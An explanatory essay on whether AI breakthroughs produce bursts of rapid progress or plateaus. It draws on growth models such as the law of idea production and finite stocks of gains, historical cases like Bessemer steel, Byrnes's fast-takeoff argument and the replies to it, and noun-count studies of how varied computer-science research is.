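# Does a breakthrough in AI lead to a burst of easy progress or to a plateau?

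## The question and the simple models behind it

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) tends to advance in two stages. A breakthrough, or proof of concept, shows for the first time that a technique works. Other people then make the technique cheaper, faster or more accurate, which is called follow-on innovation. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements, known as low-hanging fruit, first. People who study technical progress disagree about what happens to its pace after a breakthrough puts a lot of low-hanging fruit within reach.

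One well-documented case is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It showed that a language model trained only to predict the next word could write coherent paragraphs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's level of error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings of efficiency.

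The nanoGPT speedrun is a public example of this kind of work. Since May 2024, entrants have raced to train a model to a fixed GPT-2 standard. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, count 77 records by the spring of 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Many of the records took little effort. One entry gained 32 percent by combining several techniques that other projects already used, another gained 8 percent by upgrading PyTorch, the underlying software library, and a third lowered a single constant from 30 to 15. A few records were more substantial. In October 2024 Muon, a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters at each step of training), cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, later adopted it.

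Progress on the speedrun also slowed. Entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 7.2 by November 2024, roughly 2.6 doublings of speed in six months. The next 2.4 doublings took about seventeen months. Without knowing how many hours entrants put in, it is hard to tell whether fewer people were trying or fewer gains were left to find.

### Burst, plateau or steady trend

Suppose a technology's efficiency had been doubling once a year before a breakthrough. In a burst, it doubles two or three times a year for a while, then returns to about once a year. In a plateau, growth drops well below one doubling a year because researchers have nearly used up the available improvements. On a steady trend, efficiency keeps doubling about once a year after the breakthrough. A plateau can follow a burst, so rapid progress right after a breakthrough is not evidence against a later slowdown.

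A breakthrough can raise the level of a technology without a lasting rise in its growth rate. If a technology that usually doubles once a year doubles four times in the year of a breakthrough, then goes back to one doubling a year, it stays eight times better than it would otherwise have been but improves no faster than before. Economists call this a level effect. The claim that a breakthrough has a lasting effect on the growth rate is much stronger, because it implies that the ratio between the new path and the old one grows every year.

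Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, used the distinction to explain why US income per person had grown at a steady rate of about 1.8 percent a year for 125 years. Over the later part of that period Americans spent many more years in school, and the share of workers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993. Growth should have sped up if extra research raised it permanently, or slowed again if the lift was only temporary, but it did neither. Jones argued that each rise in schooling and research did give a temporary lift, and that the lifts followed each other closely enough to look like one constant rate. By this accounting, they supplied more than 80 percent of US growth from 1950 to 1993. World population growth, the only source that could continue indefinitely, supplied less than 20 percent.

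Such a trend has to slow eventually, because the share of workers in research cannot rise forever. Steady AI progress could also depend on an input that cannot keep rising, so a straight line on a chart would not by itself show whether the progress can last.

### The law of idea production

The equation that economists most often use to connect research with progress goes back to Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many earlier models implied that a larger research workforce would raise the growth rate permanently, and Jones argued that the record of the industrialized economies contradicted them. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article by a research group that tracks trends in AI, applies the revised law to software in this form:

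growth of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the level of the technology. For AI it is usually algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model of a given quality takes half as much computation. The left-hand side is proportional growth, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 200. E is research effort, the people and other resources that go into finding improvements. Economists usually measure it as research spending divided by a researcher's wage, which gives something like a number of researchers. θ (theta) is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.

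λ (lambda) allows for duplication. Teams that work in parallel sometimes find the same thing, so twice as many researchers may make fewer than twice as many discoveries. At λ = 1 they make exactly twice as many. At λ = 0.5 they make only 1.4 times as many.

β (beta) stands for diminishing returns, or how much harder the next proportional improvement becomes as the technology advances. If β and λ are both 1, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before. If β is 0.5 and λ is still 1, it takes 1.4 times as much. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, describes two forces behind this number. Past discoveries can make researchers better at their work, which economists call standing on shoulders. They can also use up the obvious ideas, much as anglers find each catch harder in a pond that holds only 100 fish. The first force prevails when β is below 1, and researchers then find more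 new ideas per head as A rises. Even so, for any β above zero, a further doubling costs more than the last one did, because it is a bigger step from a higher base.

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the effort behind it. When λ = 1, it equals θ · A^(−β), so it falls as the technology improves whenever β is positive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found such a fall in a range of industries.

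Steady growth then takes ever more effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, go through the step. For A to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the law has to stay constant. The factor A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A, while E^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of E. They offset each other only when β × growth of A = λ × growth of E. Rearranging gives

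growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E = r × growth of E

The ratio r is the returns to research effort. It is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. At r = 0.5, effort has to grow by 40 percent a year to keep the technology growing by 20 percent. (If AI systems took over the research themselves, r = 1 would become a threshold, above which progress could speed itself up.)

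When effort stays flat, the law has an exact solution in which A^β rises by the same amount every year. The growth rate of A therefore falls, and eventually it is close to 1/(βt), where t is the number of years elapsed. The growth rate in year 40 is about half what it was in year 20. It never reaches zero, and A has no upper limit.

The equation has no term for a breakthrough, but one natural way to represent one is as a rise in θ, so that the same effort yields more. If θ doubles, growth doubles at once. A then rises faster, which makes A^(−β) shrink faster than the growth of effort can offset, so growth falls back toward r times the growth of effort. The burst has a lasting level effect: A ends up higher than on its old path by a factor of 2^(1/β), which is 2 when β is 1. The burst is shorter when effort grows rapidly. If effort doubles every year and λ is 1, the excess over the long-run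 growth rate roughly halves each year once it has become small.

Real technologies can also jump. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, improved its efficiency in small steps from 2013 on, and it jumped in 2020 when they added neural networks. Erdil and colleagues put random jumps into the law to handle records like this one, since fitting a smooth version can bias the estimates of β and λ.

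### A finite stock of gains

A breakthrough might instead open a limited set of improvements and no more. Cunningham and Shetty picture them as apples on a tree. Each unit of effort finds a constant share of the apples still hanging, so after x units of effort the share picked is

1 − e^(−kx)

where k sets how quickly a picker finds apples. The formula rises steeply at first, flattens, and approaches 1 without reaching it.

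Suppose a breakthrough makes 10 doublings of efficiency possible, a factor of 1,024 in all, and each unit of effort finds 20 percent of the doublings that remain. With one unit of effort a year, the first year yields 2 doublings, the second yields 1.6 of the remaining 8, and the third yields 1.28 of the remaining 6.4. Each year yields four-fifths as much as the year before.

Progress follows a different path if effort grows. Suppose effort doubles each year, from 1 unit to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The first year again yields 2.0 doublings, which leaves 8. In the second year, the first unit yields a fifth of those 8 and the second yields a fifth of what is left, for a total of 2.9. The four units in the third year yield 3.0 of the remaining 5.1. Only 2.1 doublings are left by the fourth year, and eight units yield 1.7 of them. In the fifth year, sixteen units yield 0.3. Progress speeds up, peaks in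 the third year and then falls sharply while effort is still doubling. Someone who saw only the first three years would have no reason to expect the fall.

Some improvements do have a ceiling of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out one heavy calculation on a chip. A kernel that runs at 50 percent efficiency can at most double its efficiency. A similar limit arises when a process has several parts. If a training run has two steps that each use half the computation, removing the first only doubles the efficiency of the whole run, and further gains have to come from the second. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They point out that the efficiency of other algorithms has risen by orders of magnitude and may continue to rise by large factors, so a low ceiling on one component is little evidence of a low ceiling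 for AI as a whole.

The size of the stock depends partly on who is searching. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, an AI agent is a cheap picker that can reach only the lower branches. It makes quick progress and then stalls, and more spending on the same agent does not help. A stronger agent can reach higher, so each new generation brings another one-time jump. In standard models of AI-assisted research, AI raises the pace of discovery for as long as it is used, which produces a lasting rise in growth rather than a level effect. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that their model makes a simplifying assumption that the chance of finding one apple does not depend on which others a picker has already found. Real researchers learn where to look, and it is unclear how much that would change the results.

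### Where the models part

The table compares the finite stock with the law of idea production. For the law, β and λ are both 1, and θ is set so that the first year also yields two doublings.

| Doublings found in | Finite stock, constant effort | Finite stock, effort doubles yearly | Law, constant effort | Law, effort doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Year 2 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
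| Year 3 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Year 4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Year 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With constant effort, the early years are a poor guide to how the models differ over the long run. In this example, progress at first slows more sharply under the law than under the finite stock, though a smaller β would make the law's slowdown milder. But progress under the law never stops. It reaches the tenth doubling in year 341 and continues, while the finite stock runs out just short of ten doublings.

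When effort grows fast, the difference shows within a few years. Under the law, growth settles at one doubling a year, which is r times the growth of effort, and stays there while effort keeps doubling. The finite stock is almost empty after five years. These columns are the more relevant ones for AI, since estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues have total staff at the leading companies growing two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Telling the two models apart therefore requires a record of effort as well as progress. Steady growth while effort keeps rising fits the law, but a collapse in growth while effort is still rising fast suggests that the stock is running out.

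Both models can describe the same search, and which one applies depends on the value of the last apples. If every apple adds the same number of doublings, the total is finite. Cunningham and Shetty show that their tree reproduces the law when the value of the last apples has no limit, so that A keeps growing as the share picked approaches 100 percent. The answer therefore depends on whether the improvements that are hardest to find are also large enough to justify the search. A new breakthrough can also open a new stock of improvements before the old one is empty, and then the interval between breakthroughs matters as much as the size of any one stock.

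### Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a model of a given quality took 10^24 operations last year and takes 10^23 this year, efficiency has risen tenfold, or by 3.3 doublings. Epoch AI multiplies training compute by the gain in efficiency to get effective compute. A developer with ten times the efficiency and three times the compute can train a model that would have taken thirty times the original compute with the old methods. The word "algorithmic" can mislead, because Epoch AI attributes a large part of the measured gains to better training data.

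Capability is what a model can do. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as a result of both efficiency and training compute, so it can rise while efficiency stays constant if developers spend more on compute.

Efficiency can also rise while the best models get no better. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the language model BERT's capability with 3 percent of its training compute. By the definition above, this is an enormous gain in efficiency. But developers first had to train the larger model, and distillation doesn't add abilities that the larger model lacks.

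Efficiency also depends on scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 training operations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as many operations. Part of a measured gain in efficiency can therefore come from running an existing idea at a larger scale, without any new discovery.

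The amount of capability gained from a given improvement in efficiency may also change. Cunningham and colleagues point out that efficiency could accelerate without capability doing so, for instance if models were close to a hard limit on what they could do. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI software, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Tests tend to cover skills that are easy to measure, and developers can tune a model for a test without improving it much elsewhere. A burst of progress could therefore be obvious in coding benchmarks but barely noticeable in most people's work.

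## The case for a burst

People who expect a burst argue that a breakthrough exposes many improvements nobody has looked for. Before the breakthrough, nobody knows whether the technique works, so few people spend time improving it. Once someone shows that it does, many people start looking for improvements at about the same time, and the first ones they find tend to be large and easy to make. Research effort therefore rises just when it is most productive, and progress speeds up until most of the easy improvements have been found.

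Economists have worked out this idea in several ways, and they disagree about what sets off a burst and what ends it.

### From breakthrough to barrier

Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, defined the life of a technology as the period between a major breakthrough and the next major barrier. He traced the barriers to the laws of nature and the properties of materials. He argued against economic models in which the chance of a successful innovation depends on research spending and hardly at all on earlier discoveries. If those models were right, he wrote, technical progress would be much smoother than it is.

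Steel was one of his main examples. Smelting iron ore takes about 1,100°C, which furnaces had reached by the late Middle Ages, but making steel in bulk takes more than 1,540°C. Raising a furnace from 1,300°C to 1,350°C was worth little, because it made no new process possible. Going from 1,500°C to 1,550°C was worth far more, because it made bulk steel possible, and another 50 degrees would have been worth much less. Henry Bessemer reached the necessary temperature in the 1850s by blowing air through molten iron, so that the burning carbon heated the metal. Other inventors soon improved the process and adapted it to iron high in phosphorus, and builders and manufacturers used the cheap steel in suspension bridges, skyscrapers, barbed wire and tin cans.

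Ayres compared the burst that follows the fall of a barrier to a gold rush. In his account, the yield per unit of research is likely to rise at first, because newcomers build up shared knowledge, such as ways of measuring and fabricating, that makes everyone's work easier. It then drops sharply as they use up the best ideas. In the finite-stock model and the law of idea production, by contrast, the yield is highest at the start. If Ayres is right, a burst can take time to build up even when effort is constant.

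One of his two records of the decline is for rayon tire cords. The first $60 million that companies spent developing them raised performance ninefold, the next $15 million raised it by 25 percent, and the last $25 million by 5 percent. Spending per doubling of performance therefore rose from about $19 million to $47 million and then to $355 million. By the end, nylon was already better, and polyester was improving quickly.

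The other record concerns cracking, which breaks heavy oil into gasoline. The original process of 1913 cost $92,000 to develop and doubled the gasoline from each barrel. Three later processes cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and improved the fuel's performance by 22, 35 and 25 percent. The largest jump in cost came with the second process, which cost 76 times as much as the first. The cost per percentage point of improvement was about the same for the third process and roughly doubled for the fourth. The low cost of the first process was therefore a poor guide to later costs. Performance did not improve again after 1942.

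On this view, a burst ends when research reaches the next barrier, which people in the field often cannot remove themselves. Ayres thought that the strength of available materials was holding back steam engines, turbines and several other mature technologies. Advances in other fields can remove such barriers. Electric furnaces, which passed 2,000°C around 1900, let metallurgists make alloys that no earlier furnace could melt. But Ayres picked his cases to illustrate the theory, and he admitted that figures on the rising cost of improvements were surprisingly scarce.

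### When researchers choose to move on

Two other theories explain the timing of bursts by the choices researchers make. In *Long Waves and Short Waves*, Jovanovic and Rob (1990) modelled people who divide their effort between extensive search, which looks for major new discoveries, and intensive search, which refines old ones. The model's behaviour depends only on what researchers believe about technologies they have not tried and on the cost of a new discovery relative to a refinement.

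Garfagnini and Strulovici (2012), in *Social Learning and Innovation Cycles*, built a closely related model that shows why refinement pays less as it goes on. They place technologies along a line, with a payoff that wanders up and down at random from one point to the next. Someone who has tried two points, l and r, has a fair idea of what lies between them and is least sure about the middle. The variance of the payoff at a point x between them is

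σ² · (x − l)(r − x) / (r − l)

where σ sets how much the payoff wanders. Uncertainty is useful here, because a researcher who finds something worse can go back to the best technology already known. If the two points are 4 units apart and σ is 1, the variance in the middle is 1. After someone tries the middle, the most uncertain points left have a variance of 0.5, and after another round 0.25. Each round leaves less to hope for. Eventually an expensive jump beyond the explored stretch is worth more than another refinement, and a new cycle starts.

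The model complicates the simple picture of a burst in two ways. First, when a jump pays off well enough, the next researcher jumps again, and refinement follows only when a jump is less successful. Second, the cycles end. Eventually a jump fails badly, the next generation goes back to refining what it has, and nobody learns more about what lies beyond it. Garfagnini and Strulovici attribute this to people ignoring how their experiments benefit later generations, so a far-sighted funder could keep the cycles going.

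Olsson (2001), in *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?*, put profit at the centre. New ideas come from combining old ones, and each combination uses up some of the available opportunity. As incremental innovation nearly exhausts it, profits fall toward zero. Only then do costly and risky drastic innovations become worth attempting, and a successful one opens a new stock. Olsson (2005), in *Technological Opportunity and Growth*, describes opportunity as a resource that people can exhaust in the short run but renew in the long run. Growiec and Schumacher (2012), in *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence*, write the core of the theory as two equations:

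change in A = C

change in B = R − C

A is the stock of useful knowledge, B the stock of opportunity, C the flow of incremental innovations and R the flow of radical ones. Every incremental innovation adds to knowledge and takes the same amount from opportunity. Radical innovations add to opportunity and have no direct effect on productivity.

Under a rule like Olsson's, a burst can end well before its stock runs out. In the previous section's example, with a finite stock of ten doublings and constant effort, the yearly yield falls from 2.0 doublings to 1.0 in the fourth year and 0.8 in the fifth. If a year spent looking for the next breakthrough is worth one doubling on average, researchers should switch to that search after the fourth year, leaving about four doublings unfound. If the search is worth only 0.3 doublings a year, they should keep refining for nine years. A burst therefore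 lasts longer when the next breakthrough looks difficult or unlikely.

In Olsson's model, all researchers work on either incremental or radical innovation at any one time, so they switch abruptly between the two. Growiec and Schumacher let both go on together and find that progress can still rise and fall in cycles without random shocks. They also find that growth stops in the long run if radical innovation responds too weakly to existing knowledge, compared with how strongly incremental innovation responds to opportunity.

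Ayres and Olsson would give different advice to someone funding research in a field with poor returns. Ayres thinks extra money achieves little until some barrier is overcome, often in another field, whereas Olsson thinks the poor returns push researchers toward the next breakthrough. The evidence is too thin to choose between them. Olsson reports only some empirical support for a link between low growth and intense drastic innovation. Camuffo, Gambardella and Pignataro (2024), in *Search Speed and Theory Discovery*, studied all US public firms with at least one patent between 1980 and 2021 and found that firms that exploited their existing approach faster also explored more new areas. That fits the idea that quick refinement leads to the next search, but well-run firms might just do both faster.

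### Cheap gains and quick gains

Arguments for a burst often conflate the claim that a breakthrough makes easy improvements available with the claim that those improvements arrive quickly. The first is about progress per unit of effort, and the second is about progress per year. From the same stock of ten doublings, one unit of effort a year yields 2 doublings in the first year, ten units yield 8.9, and a tenth of a unit yields 0.2. If the technology had been doubling once a year before the breakthrough, 0.2 doublings would look like a slowdown, even though improvements are equally easy to find in all three cases.

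Ayres's history describes many long delays after a first success. Years passed between the Wright brothers' first aircraft and one that was ready to sell. Thomas Edison opened his first practical generating plant in 1882, but electricity became available in large quantities only in the 1890s, and the electric arc furnace came around 1900. More thought in 1882 could not have brought the furnace much sooner, because it needed a large supply of current. Other technologies developed faster. Bell Laboratories had working transistors by 1948, within about eight years of setting out to find a better switch, and a team of three did most of the work.

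The delay after a breakthrough depends on how many people can start work, how long each experiment takes, and whether the supporting technology exists. People who expect a fast burst in AI usually make an argument about at least one of these factors.

### Byrnes's argument for a very fast burst

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on how the brain learns, defends an extreme version of this case. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that large language models (LLMs) will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in nearly every field. He expects a different paradigm, or basic approach, to get there, probably one that resembles the brain's own learning algorithm. Once that paradigm does anything impressive, he thinks, reaching superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of further work. In his reading, the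 scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He thinks the gap would last at most two calendar years, and he does not rule out a single training run that reaches both the first impressive result and superintelligence within a week.

Byrnes starts from the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The design has to fit into a genome of some 25,000 genes that also specifies the rest of the body, and it changed little after the human line split from that of chimpanzees. People with that same brain later invented farming and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which LLMs lack and researchers have yet to find. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system of this kind, with a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading LLMs in 2022.

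Byrnes also argues that little work would remain after the first impressive results. LLMs learn mostly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, limits them to roughly what humans already know. A system that learns without imitation would not be useful as early, and anything that could keep it from superintelligence would probably also have kept it from doing impressive work. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it far beyond that level.

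Byrnes then challenges people who expect a gradual transition to name a bottleneck that would be slow to remove. The bottleneck would have to allow impressive results but still keep the paradigm short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He cannot think of one. He rules out compute because he expects training runs to take a couple of weeks. He also rules out missing details because, once researchers understand the brain's method in outline, he expects them to fill in the rest quickly from about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

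Byrnes places the easy gains at a different point than Ayres's gold rush does. He expects researchers to make the easy efficiency gains early, while the paradigm still looks like an academic curiosity. Outsiders would see a burst mainly because the first visible results come near the end of the work. His argument doesn't depend on AI systems speeding up the research, though he expects them to shorten the last part of it. Under the law of idea production, effort can stay flat because each step over that stretch takes very little work.

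Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies are seldom delayed by the lack of an idea that someone could have had years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also compares the missing insight to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory. Nobody had found a proof when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize, but he noted that this did not mean a proof had to be long or complicated. He expects LLMs to help in the search for the new paradigm only as ordinary research aids, like search engines.

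### Replies to Byrnes

Several commenters on Byrnes's post took up his challenge to name a bottleneck. One expected the first version of any new paradigm to be poor. It might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and the bottleneck would be the years of algorithmic work needed to close that gap. Developers could also combine the early version with LLMs, so that it joined the existing trend without a jump. The commenter argued that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a large computing cluster would have a system that automated much of AI research. LLMs also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but they took many years to develop.

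The same commenter pointed to chess and Go, where programs took many years to go from the level of ordinary players to that of champions. In 1987, Ayres reported that the best chess programs were still well below the best players and that their progress had slowed. Ten years later, a computer beat a reigning world champion in a match for the first time. The commenter estimated that AlphaZero needed about 30 to 300 times more compute to go from the level of a skilled human to strongly superhuman play.

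Byrnes answered that LLMs correspond to the older Go programs, which played decently, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors, which overtook them. One training run of AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, fits his picture. Between its 15th and 40th hours of training, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. But the commenter who cited the run warned that such comparisons can make progress look too fast, since the final version used a larger network and trained for much longer. If LLMs are like the older Go programs, they should also be able to do a large share of human work before the new paradigm arrives, and the new paradigm should then need a year or two and a great deal of compute. That conflicts with Byrnes's own scenario, in which a small group with a few chips surprises an unprepared world.

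Byrnes agrees that the first versions of a new paradigm will work badly. But he argues that they will not impress anyone, and that getting from them to good versions may take only 0 to 30 person-years of work. This explains why outsiders might see no warning, but it assumes that the final stretch is short, which the critics doubt.

Another commenter objected that the brain might depend on something like 20 separate innovations, each of which is hard to find and makes a system somewhat smarter. Evolution works by small steps, so each innovation should have been useful by itself. Researchers could then find a few, build something impressive and still need a long time to find the rest. In a further reply, a commenter defended Byrnes by arguing that copying is different from evolving. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually, but someone who rebuilds a modern one piece by piece may have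 nothing that works until the last piece goes in.

Nobody understands the cortex well enough to settle how many pieces there are, and Byrnes himself mentions dozens of rival theories of what its layers do. This ignorance also weakens his argument about bottlenecks, since people are bad at foreseeing obstacles in machines that nobody has built. After the hydrogen bomb, most scientists assumed that fusion reactors would be little harder to build than fission reactors, but then they ran into unknown instabilities in the hot gas. Ayres lists several misjudgments of this kind and says that problems turn out easier than experts expect "just occasionally", with the transistor as his best example. Byrnes later studied how LLM algorithms had improved, published the results in February 2026, and wrote that he stood by his original post.

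### Alexander on how soon a new paradigm could come

Scott Alexander makes a more modest argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He argues that even if LLMs cannot lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, skeptics are wrong to conclude from this that AGI is too far off to worry about.

Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. LLMs and the transformer date from 2017, so the rule gives about nine more years before an equally important advance. Modern deep learning dates from around 2010, which gives about sixteen. In a common form of the rule, something of age T has a T / (T + t) chance of lasting at least another t years. This means a 25 percent chance of a change within T/3 years, which gives his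 figures of three years for an advance on the scale of LLMs and five for one on the scale of deep learning.

The same formula gives a 25 percent chance that the next advance on the scale of LLMs takes more than 27 years. The result also depends heavily on which past event the formula counts from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers, from 1967. If AGI needs a breakthrough that deep, the formula gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving within about twenty years. His argument works against people who are sure that AGI is distant, but it is weak evidence that AGI is near.

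Alexander accepts that the next paradigm may be harder to find than the last because researchers find the easiest ideas first. But he thinks growth in the number of researchers usually cancels this effect, so the time between advances stays about the same. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon add to it, so he expects the next advance sooner than that pattern implies.

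He also argues that the gains would come quickly once someone found the new paradigm. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. A company that bet on a new approach could give it enormous amounts of compute almost at once. This removes one of the delays in Ayres's history, the wait for supporting technology, provided that the new approach runs well on chips bought for LLMs.

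Even so, Alexander does not forecast a burst. He expects companies to stay with LLMs as long as more compute keeps improving them. If compute stops helping, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives they already have, and then progress at the old rate from the point where LLMs stalled. During those months, the new paradigm could improve much faster than it had before and still only catch up with the best LLMs.

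## The case for a plateau

People who expect a plateau can accept most of the argument for a burst. But the researchers who produce the burst also use up the available improvements sooner. A more impressive breakthrough attracts more researchers, so its improvements run out faster.

In the finite-stock model, extra effort can use up even a larger breakthrough sooner. In the earlier example, with ten doublings to find and one unit of effort a year, about five remain after three years. A breakthrough with 20 doublings to find that attracts five times the effort yields 13.4 in its first year, 4.4 in its second and 1.4 in its third, leaving only 0.7.

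That matters only if nothing is ready to follow, since the larger crowd has found 19 doublings in the time the smaller group found 5. In a stronger version of the plateau view, the crowd also delays the next breakthrough, because the people who might have found it are busy refining the current one. This reverses Olsson's account, in which poor returns push researchers toward something new. If everyone has abandoned the other approaches by the time returns become poor, researchers have little to turn to.

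Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, thinks the transformer's success has discouraged people from looking for something better. According to VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*, he told a conference in October 2025 that anyone doing standard AI research should assume three or four other groups are working on something very similar. He recalled that researchers were still making small improvements to recurrent neural networks, the previous leading design, when the transformer made most of that work irrelevant.

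In the law of idea production, groups that repeat each other's work lower λ, which slows progress without ending it. Llion Jones, whose company looks for alternatives to the transformer, said that plenty of important work on it remained.

### Counting ideas as nouns

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, tried to measure whether a field uses up its variety of ideas. Growth theory usually treats the difficulty of finding new ideas as a property of the ideas themselves, so only the number of researchers matters. Lu and colleagues argue that how differently researchers think also matters, because people make a new breakthrough by combining ideas that the current one has not absorbed. They cite Tasmania, whose people lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing in the millennia after rising seas cut them off from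 mainland Australia. Formal models attribute such losses to having fewer people to learn from. AI has an enormous, well-connected research community, but if most of its members work on one approach, they may explore no more widely than a small community would.

Lu and colleagues extracted every noun from the titles and abstracts of 7.2 million English-language computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and treated each noun as an idea. A noun is "stable" in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It is new the first time it becomes stable, and dead after three years in a row without being stable, though it can come back. The number of active ideas in a year is the number of nouns that have been stable by then and are not dead.

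They then split the record at two breakthroughs. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, set off the deep-learning era in 2012, and the transformer followed in 2017. Within each of the three periods, they fitted the number of active ideas to a logistic curve, an S-shape that ecologists use for a population with limited food:

active ideas = n + H / (1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

Here n is the level inherited from the previous period, and n + H is the ceiling, or carrying capacity. The growth rate is g, and m is the year when growth starts to slow. A factor of e^(−d(t − s)) applies after a saturation year s, so the count then falls from the ceiling at a rate d.

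After each breakthrough, the share of new nouns rose sharply and then declined. The ceiling rose each time, but the count later fell below it. Lu and colleagues call the fall modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. In the LLM period, the count has also begun to bend downward, before reaching its new ceiling. Lu and colleagues conclude that the cycles are getting shorter and the declines steeper.

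They found similar cycles in structural biology, where companies have less influence over research. New nouns rose and fell with cryo-electron microscopy, a molecular imaging method that reached near-atomic detail in the 2010s. A smaller rise began in late 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaFold first showed that AI could predict protein structures well.

### Where attention went

Lu and colleagues also measured how unevenly researchers spread their attention. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract, counted how many papers shared each keyword, and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It stayed near 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 over the next eight years. For comparison, four keywords that appear in 10, 20, 30 and 40 papers have a coefficient of 0.25, while four that appear in 8,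 16, 28 and 48 papers have a coefficient of 0.33. Attention became noticeably more concentrated, though researchers were still far from all working on the same topics.

AI's share of computer-science papers also rose, from 40 percent in 2017 to more than 55 percent in 2025. Citations became more unequal, with their Gini coefficient rising from 0.60 to 0.69 before falling slightly.

Researchers also moved into AI. Lu and colleagues assigned each author to AI, systems or theory for each year and found 918,862 changes of field. About 54 percent were moves into AI and at most 46 percent can have been moves out, so the field gained people overall. But this figure covers all 36 years, and AI gained people in every one of them, including the years before deep learning, so it is weak evidence about what the transformer changed.

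The paper describes the typical migrant into AI as mid-career, which does not fit its numbers well. The likelihood of moving peaks 31.8 years after a person's first publication, when someone who first published at 25 would be about 57.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared random pairs of papers from each year between 2015 and 2025. They scored the distance between the papers in each pair from 0 (the same terms in the same proportions) to 1 (no terms in common). The average distance stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science, papers grew more alike at a nearly constant rate, which slowed slightly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this trend to the field gathering around deep learning and generative AI. Their result supports the claim that computer science has narrowed, but not the claim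 that LLMs sped up the narrowing.

Lu and colleagues think some well-meant policies will make matters worse. Several conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. In a simulation of 100 scientists, five of whom submit ten times as many papers as the rest, tying reviewing more closely to submitting shifted the accepted papers toward the tastes of those five. This is not surprising, because the simulation assumes that reviewers care much more about whether a paper suits their taste than about its quality. Lu and colleagues present the result as an illustration of what could happen, not a prediction.

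### How much the noun counts can bear

The claim that each cycle ends in a steeper fall rests on very few data points. The curve has six adjustable numbers, so it can come close to almost any six points, and the period from 2012 to 2017 supplies at most six yearly counts. The years after 2017 supply eight. LLMs have no curve of their own because the fitted periods break only at 2012 and 2017. Lu and colleagues also give no fitted rates of decline, which makes "modest" and "severe" declines hard to compare.

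The papers come from a December 2025 copy of the database, which also distorts the counts for the most recent years. No noun from 2025 can qualify as stable, since that would require papers from 2026, and a noun from 2024 qualifies only if the database already held enough papers from 2025. Any count carried to 2025 will therefore fall at the end, even if researchers are coining terms as fast as ever. Lu and colleagues say the period after 2022 is too short for a definitive claim.

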